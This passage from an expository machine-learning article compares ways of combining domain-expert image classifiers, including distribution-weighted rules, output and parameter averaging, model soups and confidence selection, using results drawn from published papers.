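Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on three collections of digits: SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers), MNIST and USPS (both greyscale handwriting). They trained one network on each and a pooled model on all three, and used 200 labelled images per domain to set the constants. To estimate the densities, they took features from the experts' networks and placed a small Gaussian bump on each training example, a standard technique called *kernel density estimation*. Accuracies are in percent:

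| Test data | SVHN expert | MNIST expert | USPS expert | Output averaging | Distribution-weighted | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.3 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| MNIST | 66.9 | 99.2 | 62.3 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| USPS | 65.6 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| MNIST + USPS | 66.7 | 96.0 | 68.1 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| SVHN + USPS | 90.4 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 76.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
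| SVHN + MNIST | 85.2 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| All three | 84.2 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 80.7 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Mean | 78.8 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 84.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 |

Output averaging does much better on SVHN than the impossibility results might suggest. The two handwriting experts each get only about one house number in six right, not far above guessing, yet averaging their outputs with the SVHN expert's gets three quarters right. Presumably the handwriting experts are often unsure, or wrong in different ways. But averaging still scores 16.6 points lower than the SVHN expert alone, and it also scores lower than the home expert on each of the other two domains.

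The distribution-weighted rule recovers nearly all of that loss. It comes within about a point of each specialist on that specialist's own domain and ties with the pooled model overall, which is a good result when nobody can pool the data. Mansour and colleagues were thinking of speech recognition, where the original recordings may no longer be available. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) mentions hospitals that may share a predictor but not patient data. If the data can be pooled, one network does the same job as three networks, three density estimates and an optimization.

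The second test used Office, a small dataset with 31 kinds of office object. Its domains are pictures from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Each network was an AlexNet, an early image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test data | Amazon expert | Webcam expert | SLR expert | Output averaging | Distribution-weighted | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.7 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 69.7 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
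| Webcam | 53.8 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| SLR | 53.4 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| Amazon + webcam | 71.4 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 74.4 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| Amazon + SLR | 73.5 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Webcam + SLR | 53.6 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| All three | 69.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Mean | 64.5 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 83.6 |

On webcam pictures, equal averaging beats the webcam specialist, 93.1% to 91.1%. The SLR expert is nearly as good there, at 89.6%, so the average has two accurate members whose mistakes probably differ. The Amazon expert gets only 53.8%, but evidently does little harm. On Amazon pictures, only one expert is accurate. The other two are right about half the time, and averaging lowers accuracy by 6 points.

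The distribution-weighted rule is 1.1 points ahead of the pooled model on average. Most of its advantage comes from test sets that include Amazon, where it stays close to the specialist while the pooled model is 3.6 points worse. So specialization sometimes helps, and a good rule for combining the experts can preserve that benefit.

Every row in both tables, though, is a source domain or a mixture of source domains, so neither experiment includes a new domain. The digits table gives some indication of what might happen on one. Suppose SVHN had been left out, leaving only the MNIST and USPS experts. They get 15.7% and 16.7% of the house numbers right. A rule that picks one expert for each image could therefore get at most 32.4% right, even if it chose perfectly and the experts' correct answers never overlapped. Hoffman and colleagues don't report a model pooled from MNIST and USPS alone, so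 we can't say whether pooling would have done better.

### Estimating the densities

The theorem assumes that we know how probable every input is under every source domain. For images, estimating these probabilities is arguably harder than classifying the images. Hoffman and colleagues think simple estimates are good enough, since the estimates only have to indicate the relative importance of the domains.

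The evidence on this is mixed. They also tested the distribution-weighted rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, predicting each review's star rating. They estimated the densities with language models based on counts of consecutive word pairs. On an equal mixture of the four categories, the mean squared error was 1.74 for plain averaging and 1.61 for the distribution-weighted rule. Cortes and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with kernel density estimation, and both methods had an error of 1.65. Across their eleven test sets, the distribution-weighted rule was better than plain averaging on three, tied on three and worse on five.

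Part of the change is in the baseline, where the decomposition shows that the experts disagreed more. In the original experiment, the four experts had a mean error of 1.99 on the mixture, so their disagreement was 1.99 − 1.74 = 0.25. In the repetition, their mean error was again 1.99, but their disagreement was about 0.33. The experts were no more accurate individually, but their mistakes cancelled out more. Cortes and colleagues don't explain the difference. It would therefore be unwise to read much into a gap of 0.1 between two combination rules on this dataset.

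In both experiments, averaging also had a lower error on the full mixture than the best single expert, which had an error of 1.91. The experts' disagreement was larger than the gap between their average error and the best expert's error. On kitchen reviews alone, in the original experiment, the disagreement was smaller than that gap, and the kitchen expert had an error of 1.46, compared with 1.62 for averaging.

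Cortes and colleagues regard density estimation as the method's weak point. Their theoretical bound for kernel density estimates grows with ε^¼ instead of ε, where ε is each expert's loss on its own domain. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, ε^¼ is already 0.32, and several other factors make the bound larger still. Cortes and colleagues replace the densities with a classifier that estimates which domain an input came from, but this has its own problems on new domains.

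### Targets outside the mixtures

The other requirement is that the target lie close to some mixture of the source domains. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) shows how the guarantee weakens as the target moves away from such a mixture. In the simplest version of the result, the distribution-weighted rule built for the closest mixture has a loss of at most Rε on the target, where R is the largest ratio between an input's probability under the target and its probability under that mixture. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common in the target as in the mixture, combining experts with a 2% error on their own domains can produce an error of up to 20% on the target.

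A cleverer rule can't improve on this bound in general. If all the experts are identical and wrong on the same 2% of inputs, any sensible way of combining them returns the predictions they share. If those inputs then become ten times as common and the rest slightly rarer, the error is exactly 20%. More general versions of the bound, which use the Rényi divergence in place of the largest ratio, are almost tight for the same reason.

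For a genuinely new domain, R may be infinite. If the target contains even one input that is impossible under every source domain, the bound is no longer finite. Sketches may be such a case, since no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces many line drawings on a white background. The rule may still work on sketches, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

To avoid dividing by zero, the theoretical version of the rule adds a small constant density to every domain. If an input is so improbable under all K source domains that this constant dominates, each expert's weight approaches 1/K. The rule therefore reduces to output averaging far from the source domains, where we wanted something better.

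Without the constant, which Hoffman and colleagues effectively left out in their image experiments, the weights depend on the far tails of the density estimates. With Gaussian bumps, a small difference in distance then makes a large difference in weight. If the nearest example from one domain is 10 bandwidths from the image and the nearest from another is 10.5, the first bump contributes about 170 times as much density as the second. Nearly all the weight goes to the first domain's expert, although the image is almost equally far from both domains. That expert may be the right one, but the mixture theorem doesn't guarantee it.

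*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) weights source classifiers using distances between whole domains instead of densities. It summarizes the style features of each source domain's images and of a set of unlabelled target images. A classifier's weight is proportional to exp(−dₖ/τ), where dₖ is the distance between its source domain's summary and the target's, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest domains. The weights change gradually with distance, and when there are few target images, a large τ brings the rule back towards a plain average. But the method needs those target images before it can predict anything, which leave-one-domain-out testing normally doesn't allow. It also uses the same weights for every target image, so the two-point example applies again if the target is a mixture.

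### Ensembles that saw all the data

Ensembles deserve their good reputation in domain generalization, but the successful ones usually consist of models trained on all the source domains, not domain experts. Their members differ only in things like random seed, learning rate or which images went into the validation set.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, tested such ensembles with leave-one-domain-out runs on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita (the camera-trap data) and DomainNet. They averaged the raw scores of independently trained networks. They also tried a second version, in which each member is itself an average of one network's parameters over the course of its training. The table shows mean accuracy over the five datasets, in percent:

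| Pretrained network | Single pooled model | Ensemble | Ensemble of parameter-averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 70.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

On PACS with ResNet-50, the plain ensemble raised accuracy from 84.4% to 87.6%. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, averaging three domain experts lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The two results aren't exactly comparable because the networks and the number of members differ, but those differences don't easily explain why averaging helped in one case and hurt in the other.

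The contrast arises because convexity guarantees only that an ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss. In a same-data ensemble, every member is a pooled model, so the ensemble's loss is no higher than a typical pooled model's on any domain. In a collection of specialists, each member was trained on one domain and is now tested on another, so the average loss is much higher. Disagreement among the specialists must reduce the loss by that difference before their averaged prediction can match the pooled model.

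Arpit and colleagues explain their results in similar terms. They split a single model's expected loss on a new domain into the loss of an ideal, very large ensemble and a variance term, which measures how much individual models differ from that ensemble. Averaging reduces the variance term but can't remove errors that all the models share. The smallest gain with ResNet-50 was on TerraIncognita, where the plain ensemble raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 49.2%.

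Ensembles also make it less important to pick the right model. Arpit and colleagues compared validation accuracy, measured on held-out source images, with accuracy on the new location throughout single ResNet-50 training runs on TerraIncognita. The rank correlations for the four locations were between 0.03 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was also poor across independently trained models. If validation accuracy is such a poor predictor of which network will do best on a new domain, it makes sense to average the predictions of several.

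Later results also show gains from averaging, though smaller ones. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) averaged the predictions of 18 pooled models on the same five datasets. Mean accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.8% with ResNet-50 and from 65.4% to 67.0% with a small vision transformer. The ensemble beat the single model on all five datasets with both networks. But the gain for ResNet-50 is about the size of the single model's standard error, and the ensemble takes 18 times as much computation to train and use.

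Their own method does about as well with one network. *Mixout* randomly replaces most of the weights with their pretrained values at each training step, which keeps the model close to the pretrained one. It reached 69.1% with ResNet-50, slightly better than the ensemble, and 66.3% with the transformer, slightly worse. Much of the gain from these ensembles can apparently be had without ensembling.

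Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also measured how often pairs of subnetworks from a single Mixout model predicted different classes. The pairs disagreed 28% of the time on OfficeHome's source domains and 43% of the time on its art domain, which they had left out of training. So even networks that learned from the same images disagree more on unfamiliar data, which gives averaging more room to improve predictions there. The extra disagreement is useful because each subnetwork has learned from all the source domains. A photo expert and a sketch expert would probably disagree more still, but much of that could come from one of them doing badly on the unfamiliar domain.

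A fair test would compare three experts with three separately trained pooled models, which use as much computation at test time. Averaging those pooled models' predictions would probably beat a single one. Chen and colleagues matched the experts' total size with a four-branch pooled network, but they trained the branches together as one model. On PACS, the experts already lose to one pooled model, and they would probably lose to three by more.

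Ensembles whose members all train on the same data don't solve the general problem either. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that they encourage models to meet conditions necessary for generalizing to new domains, but that the sufficient conditions can't be verified with only a few training domains. If every source domain is a kind of photograph, all the members can learn the same dependence on colour, and averaging their predictions won't correct for it on line drawings.

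## Averaging the experts' parameters

Averaging parameters takes less compute at test time than averaging outputs, but it loses the convexity guarantee. That guarantee applies to averages of predictions, and a network's predictions don't change in proportion to its parameters, so averaging the parameters of several good networks can produce a useless one.

### Two identical functions whose average is zero

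A simple example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units' values.

| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
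| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, unit 1 handles positive inputs and unit 2 handles negative ones. For x = 3 the output is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3. Network B does the same with its units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' outputs gives x, the correct output, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input. With weights a fraction α of the way from A to B, the output is (1 − 2α)²x, so it has already fallen to 0.25x a quarter of the way along.

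Reordering the hidden units never changes what a network computes, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent arrangements, or more than 3.6 million for ten units. Two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same arrangement. If they start from the same pretrained weights, each unit begins with the same function in both, which removes the ordering problem. Domain experts fine-tuned from one ImageNet model have this advantage, but fine-tuning can still move their weights far apart.

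### Why distance matters

For networks that stay close together, the two kinds of averaging nearly agree. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a short proof. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters of M networks, and δₘ = θₘ − θ̄ the deviation of network m. For a small deviation,

f(x; θₘ) = f(x; θ̄) + ∇f(x; θ̄)·δₘ + O(‖δₘ‖²).

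Now average over the networks. The deviations add up to zero, so the gradient term disappears, which leaves

(1/M) Σₘ f(x; θₘ) = f(x; θ̄) + O(Δ²),

where Δ is the largest distance of any network from the average.

The squared term appears even in a network that just multiplies its input x by w and then by v. If two such networks have weights (w, v) of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), both output 0.99x, but the network with their averaged weights outputs x, a gap of 0.01x. With weights of (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the gap is 0.04x, so doubling the distance between the two networks' weights quadruples the gap.

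For nearby networks, the convexity guarantee therefore holds approximately, so the loss of their parameter average is at most their mean loss plus a small error. In the example of networks A and B, the deviations are as large as the weights themselves, which makes the approximation useless.

### Linear mode connectivity

Distance is only a rough guide, because some large changes to the parameters hardly affect the error. A more direct test is to evaluate the networks on the straight line between two trained ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the *error barrier* between θ₁ and θ₂ as

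max E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)],

where E is the error rate and the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if this barrier is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues tried 30 evenly spaced values of α and accepted a barrier of less than 2 percentage points.

In one experiment, two copies of the same randomly initialized network were trained on the same images, with only the order of the images and the random augmentations differing. For every network tested except a small digit classifier, interpolating between the two copies' parameters raised the error to the level of random guessing. So starting from the same random initialization is not enough to make averaging work, even when the training data is identical.

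The result changed when Frankle and colleagues partly trained the network before copying it. Copies of a ResNet-20 stayed connected if they were made after the first 3% of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this took 20% of training. Late copies have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on the smaller networks and gave every copy a full-length training run. The barriers were the same as before.

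A pretrained network is well past this early phase, at least on its pretraining task. Domain experts then train on different data, which Frankle and colleagues did not test. They do mention earlier work in which small networks with the same starting weights stayed connected after training on disjoint subsets of the MNIST digits. Training on separate images therefore need not create a barrier, though two subsets of handwritten digits differ much less than photographs and sketches do.

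Experts might also rely on different cues, such as texture in photographs and outlines in sketches. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that two models without a linear connection are "mechanistically dissimilar", meaning roughly that they reach their answers in different ways. This can only hold if the order of the units is disregarded, because networks A and B work identically and still have a barrier between them. The proof also doesn't establish the converse, so experts that rely on different cues may still be linearly connected.

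The barrier also depends on the test data and on how good the two networks are. If two experts each get 60% of cartoons wrong and their parameter average also gets 60% wrong, there is no barrier, but the average is still a poor classifier. On PACS, the parameter average that Chen and colleagues tested beat the mean accuracy of the stand-in experts on all four new domains, so a barrier is probably not why it lost to the pooled model.

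### What model soups assume

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, made parameter averaging popular for fine-tuned models. The usual practice is to fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep the run with the best validation accuracy. They averaged the runs instead. In one experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, with random choices of learning rate, training length, augmentation and other settings. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, one of which consists of sketches:

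| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 72 models | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of outputs | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The *greedy soup* adds models one at a time, starting with the most accurate, and keeps each one only if validation accuracy doesn't fall. This filters out models that a high learning rate has moved into a separate low-error region of parameter space.

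The plain average gained 3.6 points over the best single model on the shifted data. That gain explains why people would try averaging domain experts, but the 72 models all started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same images and, apart from the runs with high learning rates, were fine-tuned only modestly.

Domain experts normally start from the same pretrained encoder, which is everything below the final classification layer. The final layer, the *classification head*, is new because PACS and ImageNet have different classes. Each expert's head may start from different random values unless the people training the experts give every head the same ones. Whether fine-tuning is modest depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which they can also control.

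Domain experts by definition break the requirement that the models share the same training data. Different data can pull the parameters in different directions, which may create a barrier. Even without a barrier, weak specialists can make the averaged model worse, just as they do when the experts' outputs are averaged.

Greedy selection also helps less with domain experts. It selects for accuracy on images like those in the validation set, and if those images come from the source domains, that accuracy may not carry over to a new domain. In the CLIP experiment, greedy selection raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1 points over the plain average but lowered it by 0.7 points on the shifted test sets.

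### Where domain experts drift apart

Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, examined the drift layer by layer. They fine-tuned a vision transformer separately on the photographs, cartoons and sketches of PACS, with art as the new domain. The encoders all started from the same pretrained weights, and the heads started from scratch. For each layer, they wrote its parameters as one vector and measured the angle between two experts' vectors.

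The angles were small in the early layers, grew with depth and jumped at the classification head, where some pairs of domains were more than 80 degrees apart. Ambekar and colleagues think the early layers detect edges, textures and shapes that all the domains share, while the head adapts to how the classes look in one domain. The vectors also differed in length, which gives an expert with a longer vector more influence on the average.

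The jump at the head may be partly an artefact of initialization. If the heads started from separate random values, the angle between them was close to 90 degrees before training began, whatever the domains, because two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Ambekar and colleagues argue that large angles weaken the averaged network because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. For two vectors a and b of equal length r at an angle φ,

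‖(a + b)/2‖² = ¼(r² + r² + 2r² cos φ) = ½r²(1 + cos φ) = r² cos²(φ/2),

so the average has length r cos(φ/2). At 90 degrees, it keeps 71% of the length and loses 29%. At 120 degrees, it loses half. Ambekar and colleagues give a loss of 50% or more as an example of a critical level, which two nearly perpendicular heads don't reach. More experts make it worse, though. The average of K mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length shrinks by a factor of 1/√K, so three experts would lose 42%.

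*Model soups* seems to show the opposite, since wider angles between two fine-tuned models went with larger gains from averaging them. But Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the two models' changes from the pretrained parameters, θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀, while Ambekar and colleagues compared the full parameter vectors. Suppose the pretrained vector has length 10, and each expert moves a distance of 1 from it, at right angles to that vector and to the other expert's move. The angle between the changes is 90 degrees, but the angle between the full vectors is about 8 degrees, and averaging shortens them by only 0.25%. Encoders can therefore learn quite different things and still shrink very little when averaged. Heads trained from scratch have no long pretrained vector to keep the angle between them small.

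### Does shrinkage change the predicted class?

Uniform shrinkage of the head doesn't change the prediction on its own. If all the head's weights and biases shrink by the same factor, so do the class scores, and their order stays the same. In the earlier example, the cartoon expert gave dog, horse and giraffe scores of 1, 2 and 0. Halving them lowers the probability of horse from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02, but horse still has the highest score. The shrinkage would therefore affect any rule that relies on confidence without changing the expert's accuracy.

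Uneven shrinkage can change the prediction. The head has a separate weight vector for each class, and the experts' vectors may be more closely aligned for dogs than for horses. If averaging shrinks the horse score to 40% of its value, from 2 to 0.8, and the dog score to 90%, from 1 to 0.9, the prediction changes from horse to dog. A single angle computed for the whole head can't show this difference between classes. Shrinkage inside the encoder may also matter, because each transformer block adds its output to its input, and a shrunken block contributes less to the sum.

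A more serious problem can arise when the heads and the encoders both differ. Let gₖ(x) be the features from expert k's encoder and Wₖ its head, so that its scores are Wₖgₖ(x). If all the experts had the same encoder g, averaging the heads would give

[(1/K) Σₖ Wₖ] g(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Wₖg(x),

which is exactly the average of the experts' raw scores. The heads could be at any angle, and parameter averaging would do no worse than averaging those scores.

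Now let the encoders differ, and suppose that the averaged encoder produces roughly the average of their features. The scores of the averaged network are then about

(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢgⱼ(x).

With three experts there are nine terms. Three of them combine a head with its own encoder. The other six combine one expert's head with another's encoder, such as the sketch expert's head with the photo expert's encoder, and these pairs were never trained together. The six extra terms do little harm if the encoders have stayed similar, but otherwise they can favour the wrong class even when every expert is right.

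The layer analysis is a good reason to be careful with heads, so Ambekar and colleagues give heads and encoders separate coefficients. But the analysis doesn't establish that plain averaging fails. In their PACS tests with the same type of network, a fixed parameter average scored 83.9%, compared with 80.5% for an ensemble of outputs.

### Soups of pooled models

The best-known success of parameter averaging in domain generalization is *Diverse Weight Averaging* (DiWA), by Ramé and colleagues. It averages pooled models rather than domain experts, and these models differ in settings such as learning rate, dropout and data order. Every run starts from the same encoder and can also start from a shared head, trained beforehand with the encoder frozen.

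With this shared head and a ResNet-50, a single pooled model scored 65.6% on average over the new domains of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Averaging the outputs of 20 runs gave 67.2%, averaging their parameters gave 67.6%, and averaging the parameters of 60 runs gave 68.0%. On PACS, the single model scored 85.9% and the 20-run parameter average 88.7%. Parameter averaging thus gave about the benefit one would expect from an ensemble, with only one network to run at test time.

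The method is sensitive to how the runs differ. The next table shows accuracy in percent for 20 pooled runs on the art domain of OfficeHome, which they had not seen:

| How the 20 runs differ | Parameter averaging | Output averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shared initial head, mild range of settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial heads, mild range of settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared initial head, extreme range of settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

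Different initial heads improved the ensemble, presumably because its members made more varied mistakes, but made the parameter average worse. With extreme settings, both got worse, but parameter averaging lost 10.7 points and fell below the 62.9% of a single pooled model. These runs all used the same data, so a soup can fail even when none of its models is a specialist. Domain experts with separate random heads also differ in their training data, in addition to the difference in heads that already harms the average.

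Ramé and colleagues explain the gains with a formula for the expected squared error of the parameter average of M runs:

bias² + (1/M) variance + ((M − 1)/M) covariance + O(Δ̄²),

averaged over the test data. The variance measures how much predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate in the same direction. The last term is the cost of averaging parameters instead of outputs, and it grows with the distance between the runs. Useful ingredients therefore make different predictions but have similar parameters, two aims that often conflict.

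Like output averaging, parameter averaging does not remove the bias. Ramé and colleagues found that it did not help on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which the relationship between colour and label reverses in the new domain. It works better when only the appearance of the images changes, because the runs then tend to disagree more and variance is a larger share of the error.

The formula also assumes that all the runs use the same training procedure and source data, and so have the same bias. A photo expert and a sketch expert are trained on different data, so their biases differ. One may be nearly right about cartoons on average while the other is consistently wrong, and averaging more runs of each would not correct that error.

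### Specialists that start from a pooled model

One way to keep experts similar is to train a pooled model first and specialize afterwards. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, tried this on DomainNet. They trained a generalist on all the source domains, made one copy per domain, trained each copy on its own domain only and averaged the copies' parameters. For comparison, they also averaged *checkpoints*, the parameters that a single generalist had at different points during training. Accuracies on each new domain are in percent:

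| New domain | Plain pooled model | Average of specialists | Average of generalist's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 51.1 | 52.9 | 55.2 |
| Infograph | 21.2 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Quickdraw | 13.9 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Sketch | 52.0 | 51.3 | 57.4 |
| Real | 63.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Clipart | 63.0 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Mean | 44.1 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

The specialists' average beat the plain pooled model by 2.0 points, so a soup of domain experts can outperform a single model on new domains. About half of the gain came from infographics, the only domain where the specialists also beat the generalist's checkpoints. On sketches, they scored 6.1 points below the checkpoints and slightly below the plain pooled model.

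Teterwak and colleagues suggest that each domain may have too little data to train a good specialist. That could be right, but the problem would then probably be worse on the other common benchmarks, which have far fewer images than DomainNet's approximately 590,000.

It isn't clear that specialization helped at all. The paper doesn't compare the averaged specialists with an average of generalist copies that each continued training on all the domains. DiWA gained about 3 points on DomainNet from 20 pooled runs, so averaging alone could easily account for 2 points. The paper also gives two training schedules. In the main text, the generalist and the specialists each train for 28,000 steps. In the appendix, the generalist trains for 15,000 steps and the specialists for only 1,500 more. If the experiments used the shorter schedule, the specialists had much less time to drift apart, and the result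 is a weaker test of parameter averaging.

ResNets contain *batch normalization* layers, which rescale the values inside the network using means and variances stored during training. The averaged network produces different values from the experts, so averaging their stored statistics may not give the right ones. Teterwak and colleagues recomputed the statistics after averaging. This step is useful in any case, and it also corrects for uniform shrinkage of the layer just before each normalization.

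### Experts for different years

Averaging specialists' weights has given its most encouraging results on domains that follow one another in time. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) used datasets such as yearbook portraits, satellite images, news headlines and research papers, treating each period as a domain. The models trained on earlier periods and classified data from later ones.

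The TEA method first trains a pooled model on all the past periods. It then fine-tunes this model on one period at a time, from the most recent to the oldest, and saves an expert for each. A penalty limits how much the parameters change, and the normalization layers stay fixed. The experts therefore specialize while remaining close to the pooled model, which has already learned the general task.

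TEA also gives the experts unequal coefficients. It computes how each expert's parameters differ from the pooled model's and reduces these differences to a few main directions with principal component analysis. It then extrapolates the experts' path through this smaller space to the date of the test data. If dᵢ is expert i's distance from the predicted point, its coefficient is

αᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ)^r / Σⱼ (d_max − dⱼ)^r,

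where d_max is the largest distance and r controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate. For distances of 1, 2 and 4 and r = 1, the coefficients are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

Liu and colleagues justify this by extending DiWA's formula to experts with different biases. The bias term becomes (Σᵢ αᵢbiasᵢ)² and the variance term becomes Σᵢ αᵢ²varianceᵢ. Suppose three experts have biases of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and ignore covariance and distance. Equal coefficients give a squared bias of 0.090 and divide the variance by three. Coefficients of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 lower the squared bias to 0.026 but leave 66% of the variance. If each expert's variance is 0.05, the unequal coefficients give a lower total error, 0.059 against 0.107. If it is 0.30, the equal coefficients do, with 0.190 against 0.224. Favouring the relevant expert therefore reduces the total error only if the experts differ enough in bias to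 outweigh the added variance.

The table shows mean accuracy on future periods over seven datasets, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled model | 72.7 |
| One expert chosen at random | 71.1 |
| Expert for the latest period | 74.1 |
| Experts averaged with equal coefficients | 74.6 |
| Experts averaged with TEA's coefficients | 75.8 |
| Experts averaged with TEA's coefficients in reverse order | 70.1 |

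Equal averaging beat the pooled model by 1.9 points, even though a randomly chosen expert did worse than the pooled model. Much of this gain came from the yearbook portraits, where accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.4%. Over the other six datasets, equal averaging gained only 1.1 points and the full method gained 2.4. Training the pooled model and the experts took the same total number of steps as training the ordinary pooled baseline, although the whole procedure took about a third longer.

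The choice of coefficients clearly matters here, since reversing their order left the average 2.6 points below the pooled model. TEA can choose good ones because it is given the date of the test data and assumes that the domains change smoothly over time. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the source periods, accuracy on the satellite images fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, close to the 60.5% for equal coefficients. Photographs, cartoons and sketches have no such order to extrapolate from.

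### When a soup of specialists is safe

At a minimum, the averaged network should do no worse than its experts do on average. This requires low barriers between the experts, so they should start from the same pretrained encoder and the same initial head and be fine-tuned with moderate learning rates. Testing the soup on held-out images from every source domain, after recomputing any batch normalization statistics, can reveal a bad one before anyone uses it. If the averaged network makes clearly more errors on those images than the experts do on average, the experts' parameters are not compatible. Passing this test is less informative, because barriers can be higher on a new domain.

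Doing no worse than the pooled model is much harder. Averaging can come close to guaranteeing this only if the experts branch off from a pooled model and stay near it. If every expert's parameters lie within a distance ρ of the pooled model's, so does any weighted average of them, as long as the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. For a small enough ρ, the averaged network must predict almost the same as the pooled model on ordinary inputs, including those from a new domain. But such experts can't specialize much, and someone has to be able to pool the data. Hospitals that can't share their images could still fine-tune the same public model with the same initial head. That makes a barrier less likely, but it doesn't help their experts do well on a new hospital's slides.

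Equal coefficients are the safer default unless something reliable, such as a date, indicates which experts are relevant.

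## Trusting the most confident expert

Averaging gives weight to every expert, including those whose source domain has little in common with the test image. Confidence selection gives all the weight to the expert whose prediction has the lowest entropy, so the choice of expert depends on the input. It needs no labels, extra training or other images from the new domain. On PACS, though, it did slightly worse than output averaging.

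### From adapting one model to choosing among several

Chen and colleagues took the idea from *Tent* by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), but Tent adapts a single trained classifier as test data arrive and never compares it with another model. For each batch, it recomputes the means and variances in the normalization layers, then adjusts those layers' scales and shifts by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, recomputing the means and variances alone reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and adjusting the scales and shifts as well reduced it to 14.3%.

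Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were right more often, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss. Both findings come from comparing different images under the same model, whereas picking the most confident expert means comparing different models on the same image.

Suppose expert A is right on 90% of the images in its more confident half and 70% in the other half, while expert B is right on 60% and 40%. For each expert, lower entropy goes with fewer errors, as in Tent. But if all of B's entropies are lower than A's, confidence selection always uses B and gets 50% right, while A alone would get 80%.

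Tent also avoids relying on single predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that one prediction's entropy can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already ahead, so they optimize over whole batches, through parameters that all the images share. The method can still fail. When they adapted a network from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the house numbers of SVHN, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The network was already wrong about most house numbers before Tent made its predictions more confident.

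### Entropy as an estimate of loss

Entropy is useful here only as a substitute for the loss, which nobody can compute without labels. Take all the images to which an expert assigns the same probabilities p, and let q(c) be the fraction of them whose correct class is c. The expert's mean cross-entropy on these images is

−Σ꜀ q(c) ln p(c).

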